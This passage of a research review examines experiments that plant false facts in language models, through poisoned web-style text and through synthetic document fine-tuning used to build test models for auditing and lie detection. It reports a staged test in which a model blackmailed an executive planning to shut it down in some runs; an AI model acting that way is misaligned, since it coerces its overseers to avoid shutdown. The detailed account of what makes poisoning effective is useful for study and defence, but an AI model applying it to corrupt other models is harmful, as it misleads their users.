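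The later breakdown may have little to do with falsehood. Long training on thousands of short posts teaches a model to write short posts, whether or not they are true, as happened to Tian and Rizoiu's Llama model after training on true statements about capital cities. Churina and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model only on true statements, with the same schedule, and tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Its accuracy fell by 15 to 17 percentage points by the later checkpoints, while models of the same size trained on false text averaged 12 to 16 points below their starting score.

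These numbers show no difference between the declines after truthful and false training, although Churina and colleagues call the decline after truthful training much milder and blame the false text for the rest. The 7-billion-weight models lost more, 21 to 27 points on average, but there was no truthfully trained model of that size to compare them with. Their scores on a logic test rose from 47% to between 73% and 81%, which is odd for models that had trained on bad arithmetic. The 3-billion-weight model scored 86% on the same test before any further training, so the 7-billion-weight model's low initial score probably came from trouble with the answer format rather than the logic.

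### Other ways of asking

A model might repeat a false answer only when the question is worded as it was in training. To check this, Churina and colleagues tested some of the questions in ten formats, including sentence completion, yes-or-no and multiple choice. In their detailed example, the question is what rubber object hockey players hit back and forth, and the planted answer is a ball instead of a puck.

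Churina and colleagues report that answers to the plain question and its paraphrase changed only when all of the training statements were false, and that the choice from a list changed only when 90% were. Answers in four formats changed at 10%: the sentence completion, a negated true-or-false question, a question starting "As of today", and a request for an answer in JSON, a structured data format. They conclude that tightly constrained formats are the most vulnerable.

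The printed answers don't support that conclusion. Of the four formats that supposedly changed at the lowest dose, only the true-or-false question got an answer that mentioned a ball. The answers to the sentence completion and the "As of today" question described a small, hard disc, which fits a puck. The reply to the JSON request was about celebrating. In three of the ten formats, the model was already wrong before any training on false statements. It denied that the object was a puck, picked a hockey stick from a list that did not include one, and put the number 42 in the JSON field. These formats mostly show how badly a small model follows instructions, and the training seems to have made that worse.

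The hockey question is also a poor test, because people do play street hockey with a ball. One of the supposedly false training texts, a news item about a street hockey tournament, describes that game correctly, so a model can learn the text without changing what it had learned about pucks. The false claim that Marseille is the capital of France is a much cleaner test.

### Well-known and obscure facts

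Churina and colleagues found that some facts changed more readily than others, and that the easiest and hardest to change were largely the same across model sizes and doses. The first version of their paper lists the fastest animal and the golf term for one stroke under par as easy to change, and the word for a doctor who operates on people and the year of a global influenza epidemic as hard. They suggest that common, general facts change more easily than specialised ones.

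That explanation doesn't fit the examples well, since "surgeon" is hardly more specialised than "birdie". Nearly all the facts came from a list of common knowledge, so the experiment had few obscure facts for comparison. The choice of false answer could matter as much as the fact it replaces. It might be easier to train a model to name the tiger as the fastest animal than to name some other profession as the one that performs surgery.

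Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, made a more direct comparison using ten pairs of topics, each with a famous and an obscure one from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They judged fame by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which only approximate how often a topic appears in training data.

For each topic, the researchers took accurate articles and changed one date, place or name throughout. For example, they changed Nvidia's founding year from 1993 to 1990, moved its headquarters from Santa Clara to Sacramento, or replaced Jensen Huang with Lisa Su among its founders. They rewrote the altered articles at different lengths, turned them into questions and answers, and fine-tuned models on the result. In a test, 200 people distinguished real facts from altered ones with only 44% accuracy.

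Peng and colleagues measured how much the share of wrong answers about the altered detail rose. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 200 altered samples raised that share by 34.9 percentage points for famous topics and by 53.6 points for obscure ones. They estimate that the same damage to an obscure fact takes about 40% fewer altered samples. General ability barely changed, with the model's MMLU score falling from 68.3% to 67.1% after 250 samples about the famous topics.

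Churina and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they compared one well-known fact with another. Peng and colleagues provide much better evidence on rarity, because they varied how well known the topic was while keeping the field and the type of detail the same. Their result also agrees with the simple frequency calculation.

Peng and colleagues counted every wrong answer, not just the planted one, so dating Nvidia's founding to 1995 would raise the score as much as dating it to 1990. In one test, training on false text about Nvidia raised errors about Nvidia by about 42 points and errors about its competitor AMD by about 15, although the text contained no false claim about AMD. Some of the Nvidia errors could also come from general damage to the model. Comparison with a model fine-tuned on the unaltered articles would have shown how many, but Peng and colleagues compared their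 results with the model before fine-tuning.

### Why one consistent error works better than several

Peng and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of why a repeated error is so effective. Like Meng and colleagues, they treat part of the network as a store of keys and values, here a matrix W. A training example that pairs a key k with a false value v changes the matrix slightly, and the output for that key moves by

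γ ‖k‖² (v − Wk)

where γ is the size of the training step and ‖k‖ the length of the key. The part in brackets is the gap between the false value and the current output, so each example moves the output some way towards v. If every example contains the same false founding date, all of the steps point the same way, though they shrink as the gap closes. If the examples contain many different wrong dates, the steps point in different directions and largely cancel.

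One experiment compared a single consistent change with random changes at several places in each article, mixing the altered samples with 99 times as much ordinary text. At 200 samples, the consistent change raised errors by about a third more than the random changes did for famous topics, and by 65% more for obscure ones. This suggests that copies of one wrong founding date on the web would accumulate, while unrelated errors about the date would partly cancel.

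The calculation covers one key and one matrix, with no true statements in the training text. If true statements were added, each one would move the output back towards the correct value, and the output would settle at a weighted average of the correct and false values. Churina and colleagues' mixed corpora resemble that case.

### Large, small and compressed models

Churina and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and found that larger models were not consistently more resistant to false text. The first version of their paper describes the 3-billion-parameter model as the most resistant and the largest as the least resistant when nearly all of the text was false.

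Peng and colleagues did find a benefit, but between models much further apart in size. They compared Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2 at 7 and 72 billion. With 200 altered samples, errors rose by 37% more in the smaller models than in the larger ones for famous topics, and by 64% more for obscure topics. (These are relative differences between the increases, not percentage points.)

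They suspect that a large model stores a fact in several places, so that some copies survive when training on false text damages others. If so, removing spare capacity should make a model more vulnerable. They tested this on models that developers had compressed by pruning, which removes parts of a network, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. One pair was a 15-billion-weight model from Nvidia and its compressed 8-billion-weight version. Errors increased 17.6% more in the compressed model for famous topics and 25.5% more for obscure ones. Three other pairs showed a similar pattern.

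Every compressed model was also smaller than its original, so the comparison can't separate the effect of compression from that of size. A better test would compare a compressed model with an ordinary model of the same size. The training method might also explain why the large models changed less. Peng and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. If they used the same LoRA settings for all models, as their description suggests, the trainable part was a smaller fraction of the large models.

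Model size made no consistent difference in a related experiment about a trained habit. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) mixed 10 altered examples with 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights. The altered examples were poems or stories that mentioned something the researchers had chosen, such as Guatemala or the year 1997. When the models later wrote poems from a title, the chosen item or category appeared in 38.8% of them on average. With the most effective version of the examples, it appeared in more than 70% of the poems for 11 of the 12 models. On unrelated tasks, it appeared in fewer than 1 in 200 outputs.

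A poem about Guatemala isn't a false statement, so this is not a planted fact, and the model has no correct answer to abandon. In stories that had to include a set of given facts, the average rate was only 12.3%, which suggests that the habit is less common when the task allows less freedom. A question with one right answer allows even less freedom, but Sun and colleagues did not test such questions.

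On three models, Sun and colleagues found that the altered examples succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA but only 4.7% of the time when they trained all of the weights. They think that LoRA concentrates the effect of a few examples in a small set of changes. They also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, so the method itself may account for only part of the gap. Either way, the result raises a doubt about the numbers from Peng and colleagues, because 200 altered samples might have much less effect in ordinary continual pretraining, which usually updates all of the weights.

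### How often the false text comes round

The corpora in these experiments contain far more text about the target facts than a real update to a model would. Churina and colleagues trained only on text about these facts. If each of the four texts in a step dealt with one of the 52 facts, the same fact came up about every 13 steps, compared with every 100 in the pretraining experiments by Chang and colleagues. The Qwen models therefore had little time to forget a fact before seeing it again. Tian and Rizoiu's capital-guessing corpus was similarly dense, and nearly every direct probe in their study came to favour the planted capital.

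Peng and colleagues came closer to real conditions by mixing their altered samples with 49 or 99 times as much ordinary Wikipedia text. Obscure topics remained more vulnerable than famous ones, but the effect shrank. Judging by the graphs' axes, errors at the higher dilution rose by at most 20 percentage points for famous topics and 35 for obscure ones. At that dilution, altered text about a single topic still made up 1% of the corpus. In an update with 10 billion tokens, the same share would be 100 million tokens about one company's founding date.

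The added Wikipedia text also had little to do with the altered details, so it rarely contradicted them. Churina and colleagues included true statements that contradicted the false ones, but no unrelated text to separate them. On the web, a false claim about a well-known fact would appear among both contradicting statements and unrelated text. Neither experiment combined the two, so we can't infer from the doses they report how many false pages would change the answer of a model updated on ordinary web text.

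## Training on synthetic documents that treat a false fact as true

Safety researchers also plant false facts, because they need models with known faults to test auditing methods, which are meant to find hidden faults. They train a fault into a model, then give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is. Unlike someone who posts false pages on the web, the researchers choose all of the text for this extra training, so their experiments show how firmly training can implant a false fact under favourable conditions. They have also tested the results with much more than direct probes.

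### What the planted facts are for

To test a lie detector for language models, researchers need examples in which they are sure the model is lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples are hard to get, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model has learned to treat as true. If a model names Berlin as the capital of France, the answer is wrong, but it is a lie only if the model otherwise treats Paris as the capital.

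Researchers who plant a false fact know what they trained the model on, but Smith and colleagues doubt that this is enough to establish what the model treats as true. They think this is about as hard to establish for a fine-tuned model as for any other, and they found that a prompt alone can sometimes appear to change what a fine-tuned model treats as true.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, explain that researchers would also like to plant the false fact that no test is going on, because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only while it lasts. Other groups have used planted facts to set traps that draw out misbehaviour, or to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. These uses all fail if the model repeats the false statement but acts as if it had never been trained on it.

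### From an invented world to 40,000 documents

Rowan Wang and colleagues described synthetic document fine-tuning on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in April 2025. Slocum, Minder and colleagues adapted the method and tested it much more thoroughly in *Believe It or Not* (2025).

The method starts with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false claim is true. It contains background, supporting evidence and consequences. One false claim is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, and its description includes a discoverer, a brain-imaging study and a hedge fund that profits from the effect. These details keep the later documents from contradicting each other. If the false claim were that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, one document might give the year its usual length and another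 a different one, unless the description specified the length.

A language model then lists kinds of document in which the claim could appear, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them. Slocum and colleagues took a model already trained as an assistant, usually Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and trained it to predict the next word in 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They planted one fact at a time and used LoRA, as Peng and colleagues did.

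The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, so each fact got about 20 million tokens of false text, nearly ninety times the most that Churina and colleagues used for any fact.

### Four classes of false fact

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 facts and sorted them by how much the model's earlier training contradicted each one. The knowledge cutoff in the table is the date when the original training text ends.

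| Class | Example | What contradicts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the original training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
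| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The claim that Berlin is the capital of France would presumably count as egregious. At the other end of the scale, false claims about events after the model's training cutoff are a weak test of planting. The researchers chose surprising events that had happened and planted the claim that they hadn't, so the model often favoured the false version before it was trained on the synthetic documents.

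A claim's initial plausibility predicted much of the outcome. Before training the model on the synthetic documents, the researchers gave it multiple-choice questions and recorded the log probability of the false option. Across the 24 facts, this log probability predicted success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a much weaker predictor.

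### Using the fact in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic documents with two methods that need fewer resources. For prompting, they had Anthropic's model Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) for each fact and kept the best one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which, like Rank-One Model Editing, changes the link between a subject and an object in the weights.

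The researchers then gave the models tasks that depended on a planted fact without asking about it. One planted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, where the usual advice is 350°F. For this fact, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

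The models trained on documents and the prompted models both used the false fact in most of these tasks, except when it was egregious. The edited models mostly didn't. The paper gives the rates only as charts. Some planted facts also affected answers to distantly related questions. A false law of gravity, for example, changed a model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Although the documents were all in English, answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean followed the planted fact as often as answers in English.

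The judge could also label an answer ambiguous, and the researchers left those answers out of the rates. If 60 of 100 answers were ambiguous, 30 false and 10 true, the reported rate of false answers would be 75%. Ambiguous answers were common in Churina and colleagues' experiments, so leaving them out could matter.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to direct editing. AlphaEdit needs short statements with a clear subject and object, so the researchers had to split a story of several paragraphs into such statements. Many came out clumsy, with long phrases where the method needs a name. The poor results show that editing doesn't plant a whole story, but they are weak evidence of how well it plants a single triple such as (France, capital, Berlin), which is what editing methods were made for.

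### Arguing with the model

Prompted models used the planted fact about as readily as models trained on documents, but gave it up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in several ways. In one, they used the system prompt to tell the model that it had just been trained on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, they showed the model a text containing the planted claim and asked what was wrong with it. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns and point out contradictions.

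The models trained on documents mostly kept to the planted fact. The instruction to disregard the training made them do so only slightly less often, and in the debates they often argued back with details from the invented world. Egregious facts were again the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether a model accepts a planted fact can therefore depend on the task.

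Longer reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They tried four ways of lengthening that reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated itself. None consistently reduced the planted answers, and the model switched between the false fact and the true one in at most 10% of its reasoning texts. In one example, the reasoning included 350°F as common advice for cakes but still ended with 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training for reasoning gives models no practice in questioning what they have learned, which would leave open whether later models do better.

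Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion weights, planting false facts worked as well or better in larger models. Peng and colleagues found the opposite with 200 altered samples. The amount of text may explain the difference. A large model may need more examples before its answer changes, and 40,000 documents were enough for every size.

### Comparing the fact with true ones inside the model

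A model could learn to say false things while its internal activity still distinguishes them from true ones. To check, Slocum and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that labels a statement true or false based on the model's internal activity. They trained it on ordinary general knowledge, then applied it to the planted facts. For all but the most egregious facts, the probe usually labelled the planted claim true and the real fact false. It did the same for the prompted models, so this test can't distinguish a firmly planted fact from one the model gives up when challenged.

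In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, then trained probes to pick out the false ones among these and 20 facts they had not planted. They tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all of the events after the cutoff and three of the five events before it.

A probe's ability to separate a planted fact from true ones doesn't show that the model rejects the planted fact. The synthetic documents contain unusually many words that express surprise, and the probe may have detected that instead. More generally, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text.

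Such traces make the planted fact too easy to find, which is a problem for auditing. In a simpler version of the training, without the web pages, the models brought up the fact where it didn't belong. When asked how the US drug regulator assesses treatments for rare neurological diseases, one model brought up Relyvrio, the drug its planted fact was about. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding the web pages and by starting every synthetic document with a fixed tag, which the model was not trained to predict. The model then mentioned the subject mostly in text that began with the tag, but still gave false answers to questions about the fact.

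Even so, asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted fact. The question probably works because the documents contain words of surprise, so it may not work on a model that learned its false fact from ordinary text.

### What matters in the documents

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents matter by starting with a poor set and having Claude revise it with one aim at a time. The original documents contradicted the invented world in places, referred to the claim vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Making them consistent with the invented world and stating the claim more directly both helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less.

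The original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly artificial, but training on them still changed its answers.

Apparent authority made little difference either. The researchers rewrote the finished documents in three versions, which featured well-known real people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. All three versions worked equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss may have nothing to do with authority.

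The researchers varied how many different prompts they used to generate the documents, while keeping the number of documents fixed at 40,000. At one extreme, all of the documents were paraphrases of the invented world's description. More variety hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved use of the fact in other tasks, so testing with direct questions alone would have missed the improvement.

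The models usually began to give the planted answers after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, they gave these answers at high rates to direct questions about subtle facts and events before the cutoff. Using more documents raised the rate for egregious facts. For plausible facts, a small set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large set. For one egregious fact, the rate on open questions was 80% with 40,000 different documents but 50% with 2,000 repeated ones.

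### Whether a warning helps

A model might learn less from a document if it can tell that the document is false. Slocum and colleagues tested this by putting a warning at the top of every synthetic document. A short version said the text was there to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the invented world and pointed out which parts were untrue.

The warnings made planting less effective for egregious facts but made little or no difference for the others, even though the model identified the warning and called the documents false when asked whether they were trustworthy. The researchers also tried teaching a model about the method before planting the fact, by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post by Wang and colleagues, but it gave the planted answers just as often as without this training.

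An instruction to pretend that the fact was true did block it. The model was trained on conversations, each with a system prompt that described the invented world, called it false and told the model to act as if it were true. When the researchers removed that prompt for the test, the model no longer gave the planted answers for any class of fact. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, where it blocked the egregious facts completely but only weakened the others on a test in which the model chooses between full descriptions of the true and the false world.

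The researchers think that a model told to play a role learns the false facts as part of that role, which leaves its ordinary answers unchanged. Copying may also have contributed. The prompt described the invented world, so the model could predict much of each conversation from it, and training needed to change the weights less. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the invented world and still failed to protect the model against the plausible false facts.

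Even after a warning, the next-word objective raises the probability of "450" in a sentence about baking cakes. The model could meet that objective by learning to write 450 after a warning and 350 elsewhere, or by learning to write 450 everywhere. Nothing in the corpus favours the first rule, because the web pages seldom mention baking temperatures. A corpus that also contained many true statements without a warning might favour it, and a warning might then work better than it did here.

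Sutradhar and Roger have some evidence that adding ordinary questions to the training data helps keep a model from stating false facts where they aren't wanted. They trained a model on documents about many false facts, each preceded by a prompt that stated the fact, and wanted the model to treat a fact as true only when the prompt stated it. When they trained on the documents alone, the model also stated false facts when the prompt was empty. They then added ordinary questions without a false fact in the prompt, answered by the original model, and chose a low learning rate. Without a fact in the prompt, the model then gave false answers no more often than it had before training.

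### One model for many false facts

In that experiment, Sutradhar and Roger wanted to produce a single model that would treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it had learned in training. Synthetic document fine-tuning takes a new training run for each set of facts, so testing many hypotheses about a model's behaviour requires many runs.

The main model was Qwen3-8B, trained on about 500 documents for each of roughly a thousand facts, most of them false. For comparison, the researchers trained 25 other models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They tested the main model on those 25 facts, which were not in its training data but were given in the prompt. An answer counted only if it used the false fact and never mentioned that the fact came from the prompt.

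One false fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The researchers asked for a travel guide to Canada's capital, the name of the highest national capital in North America, and the elevation of Canada's capital. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the single model used false facts nearly as often as the separately trained models did. In practical tasks such as writing the guide, it more often revealed that it had read the fact in the prompt. Events after the cutoff worked less well throughout.

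Training on more facts made the model more likely to accept new ones. On simple questions, the acceptance rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. These rates may be somewhat high. For answers that never mention the prompt, the rates in an appendix are about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false claims from two public collections. A 27-billion-parameter model usually accepted the false fact too, but at most one answer in five did so without mentioning the prompt.

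Under push-back, the single model asserted the false fact less often than the separately trained models did. In this test, the user asks about the claim, then objects that reliable sources contradict it, and finally demands a correction. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the single model did so at the end of 47%. Further training that rewarded the single model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt raised this to 55%, still below the separately trained models. Those models also did better on questions that take the true fact for granted, such as which ferries offer the best view of New York's skyline from the Atlantic.

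Some of the 47% may come from the model following its prompt, which contains the false fact throughout the conversation. Sutradhar and Roger point out that the further training makes the result harder to interpret, since it could simply have taught the model to hide the source. The separate models had no such prompt, so a false answer from them must come from their weights.

Planting facts one at a time made the models more likely to treat other invented things as real, a side effect that the single model largely avoided. The researchers asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral named orrenite. The original model gave invented things a probability of under 1% of being real. The average was 34% in the separately trained models and 12% in the single model. Fictional things that the models knew about, such as Hogwarts, were much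 less affected, and the models still judged real things to be real. Training on thousands of documents that present one invented story as fact seems to make a model more likely to accept other unfamiliar names as real.

The results so far are disappointing for audits. The researchers put a 27-billion-parameter model in a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when the prompt contained the planted fact that the situation was real. This difference could be due to chance. The model had rarely remarked that the scenario was a test, so the planted fact had little to change.

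### What carries over to hostile poisoning

An outsider who puts false text on the web lacks most of the advantages these researchers had. Their documents all agreed, and the ordinary web pages mixed in rarely mentioned the true fact. Half of the documents were about the planted fact, so the model had little time to forget it, as in Churina and colleagues' runs. The researchers also planted the fact in the last stage of training. False text in a pretraining corpus has to survive post-training, which removed most of the planted brand preference from Graf and colleagues' larger models.

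For these reasons, the figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is not an estimate of how many an attack would need. An attack on a well-known fact would probably need far more. An attack on an obscure one might need fewer, especially if the attacker only needed to change answers to direct questions.

The effect of plausibility is more likely to carry over, because it agrees with Peng and colleagues' comparison of famous and obscure facts. Slocum and colleagues add that training on an implausible fact can change a model's direct answers, but the model can still reject the fact when asked to scrutinize it. For example, a model trained on Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals might well point out the error if asked to check a text for mistakes.

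The finding about authority is harder to apply to web text. In the experiments every document supported the same claim, so respected sources never contradicted anonymous ones. On the web, encyclopedias contradict a false page about the capital of France. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured sources that looked reliable when the training text contained conflicting claims, so authority could matter there.

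The result on warnings applies most directly to pages that tell a false story in full under a label, such as satire or an archived hoax. Fact-checks differ because they also give the true answer and argue for it.

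## Where a planted fact shows up beyond the direct question

Most uses of a fact are indirect. For example, someone can ask an assistant to plan a weekend in the French capital without asking which city that is. A direct question about the capital can't show whether a planted fact would change the plan. The models trained by Slocum and colleagues did use their planted facts in code, budgets and safety rules, but they had trained on 40,000 varied documents about each fact. After training on short, repetitive false sentences, a model can favour the planted answer on nearly every direct question while most decisions that depend on the fact stay the same.

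### The capital-guessing game

Tian and Rizoiu used a game to measure how a planted fact affects decisions. The game has eight cards in random order. One names a country's true capital, one names the planted false capital, and the other six name capitals of other countries. The trained model never sees the cards. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities, and a simple program uses the answers to pick a card. The program never changes, so any change in its picks must come from the model's answers. The training text contained nothing about the game.

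Each card has a seven-digit codeword made of ones and zeros. The first question names the four cards with a 1 as the first digit, the second question names the four with a 1 as the second digit, and so on. If the model answers every question correctly, its answers (1 for yes, 0 for no) spell out the true card's codeword. The program picks the card whose codeword differs from the answers in the fewest digits.

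The model doesn't write its answers. For a question about a group of cards S, let ℓ(S) be the log probability of "true" as the next text minus that of "false". The researchers also ask about the other four cards, S′, and count the answer as yes if

ℓ(S) − ℓ(S′) ≥ 0

The subtraction cancels any general leaning towards "true", which would otherwise turn every answer into a yes.

### One board, worked through

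Any two codewords differ in exactly four places. The table shows one set of codewords with this property, on an invented board for France.

| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris (true) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin (planted) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Madrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
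| Vienna | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oslo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cairo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lima | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 separate Paris from Berlin. The other three have the same correct answer for both cities.

Suppose the model gives the Berlin answer to question 1 and the Paris answer to everything else. Its answers are 0010101, which differ from Paris in one place and from Berlin in three, so the program still picks Paris. If the model gives the Berlin answer to only questions 1, 2 and 5, its answers are 0110001, which differ from Berlin in one place and from Paris in three, so the program picks Berlin.

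If the model gives Berlin's answers to questions 1 and 2 only, the result is 0110101, which differs in two places from each of the cards for Paris, Berlin and Oslo. The Paris card differs on questions 1 and 2, the Berlin card on 5 and 6, and the Oslo card on 4 and 7. The program breaks the tie by comparing how strongly the model favoured the mismatched answers, and it picks the card whose mismatches are weakest. If those are the answers to 4 and 7, the program picks Oslo, although every answer was correct for either Paris or Berlin.

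The planted card therefore needs three of the four separating answers, or two and a favourable tie-break. Mistakes on questions 3, 4 and 7 count equally against Berlin and Paris, so they can't help Berlin beat Paris, but they can help a third card.

### What eight models chose

Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per target country, with a matched truthful control for each. Six of the models date from 2024, Kimi-Linear from 2025 and Qwen3.5 from 2026. The percentages in the table are averages over five training runs.

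| Model | Planted answer, direct probes | Planted card, truthful training | Planted card, false training | True card, truthful training | True card, false training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
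| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

The planted capital scored higher than the true one on 95.8% to 100% of direct probes. In the game, training on false statements raised the share of planted cards by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over training on true ones. The contrast was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the planted capital on nearly every direct probe, but whose answers in the game led to the true card on 96.1% of boards.

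The game's error correction hides part of the effect, but not most of it. The smallest model chose the planted capital over the true one in every direct comparison, and 94.5% of the time when choosing among all eight cities. On a single question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the planted side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training. In the full game, the planted card won on 21.3% of boards.

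A rough calculation reproduces the last step. If each separating answer independently has a 42.4% chance of favouring the planted side, the chance that at least three of the four do so is

4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21

The larger drop, from 94.5% to 42.4%, comes when the task changes from naming a capital to judging whether a group contains it, before the program picks anything.

The true sentences left in the training text don't explain the gap either. Tian and Rizoiu removed them in one extra run for each of the two smallest models, and the planted card still gained only a few points. More false text strengthened the effect somewhat. At 4,000 statements per fact, the increase over truthful training was between 4.5 and 17.2 points in the six models they tested, and it was larger in each model than at 1,000. So decisions can keep changing after direct probes have almost reached 100%.

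### Losses to a third card

Training on the false text also made every model worse at finding the true card, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. In six of the eight models, extra picks of the planted card account for most of the loss. In Gemma-2-9B, however, accuracy fell by 26.4 points while picks of the planted card rose by only 10.3. The other 16 points came from picks of cities that the false text had never linked to the country.

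Mixed answers, as in the Oslo example, can account for part of this. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on questions that separate the true and planted capitals fell from 68.7% to 54.7%, while accuracy on the other questions rose slightly. The false fact therefore reduced accuracy only on questions whose answers it should change, even when the model's final choice looked unrelated.

For Gemma, a broader failure seems more likely. In a separate run with 128 false statements per fact, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 73.7% on the separating questions and from 89.3% to 70.2% on questions that put both cities in the same group. A false capital doesn't change the correct answer to the second kind, so the training seems to have made Gemma generally worse at both kinds of question, which a count of planted picks alone would not have shown.

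### Facts that pass the direct probe

Conversely, some decisions changed even where the direct probe found nothing wrong. With 500 false statements per fact, the two smallest Qwen models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs). In the 0.5-billion-weight model, false training moved the choice from the true card to the planted one on 63 boards, 26 of which concerned facts that had passed the probe. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the choice moved on 18 boards, 12 of which concerned such facts. At these two sizes, a pair of truthfully trained models differs in this way on only about 3 and 1.5 such boards, respectively.

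After correction for that ordinary disagreement, facts that passed the direct probe lost 6.1% of their boards to the planted card in the smaller model, and facts that failed it lost 6.6%. In the larger model, the passing facts did slightly worse, though the difference could be chance. At this dose, then, whether a fact had passed the probe did little to predict whether decisions about it had changed.

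Across countries, the size of the gap between the two answers also had no consistent relation to the change in decisions. It could have been a better guide than which answer was ahead, because many passing facts had lost nearly all of their lead. With only 11 countries per run, a weak relation would be hard to detect.

### Naming the capital first

A planted false capital affected a model's answers to related questions much more when the model wrote the capital down first. Tian and Rizoiu asked for the currency or continent of a country's capital without naming the city. One version of the prompt asked for the answer alone, and the other asked the model to name the capital first. A Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained on false capitals answered "Chilean peso" for Chile when it gave only the currency, but when it named the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. For France, it answered the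 euro when it gave only the currency, and London and then the pound sterling when it named the capital first.

The researchers counted a prompt only if the truthfully trained twin answered correctly in both formats, the falsely trained model named the planted capital when asked separately, and both the original and the falsely trained model gave the right currency or continent for the planted city. Only four of 348 prompts qualified, and all four showed the switch. Three were about Chile and one was about France, and all came from the same trained model.

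Without these conditions, the pattern is less consistent but is based on more answers. Three models of this size that were trained on false facts answered 231 questions in each format. They gave the currency or continent of the planted city 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they did not, while the truthful models never gave either.

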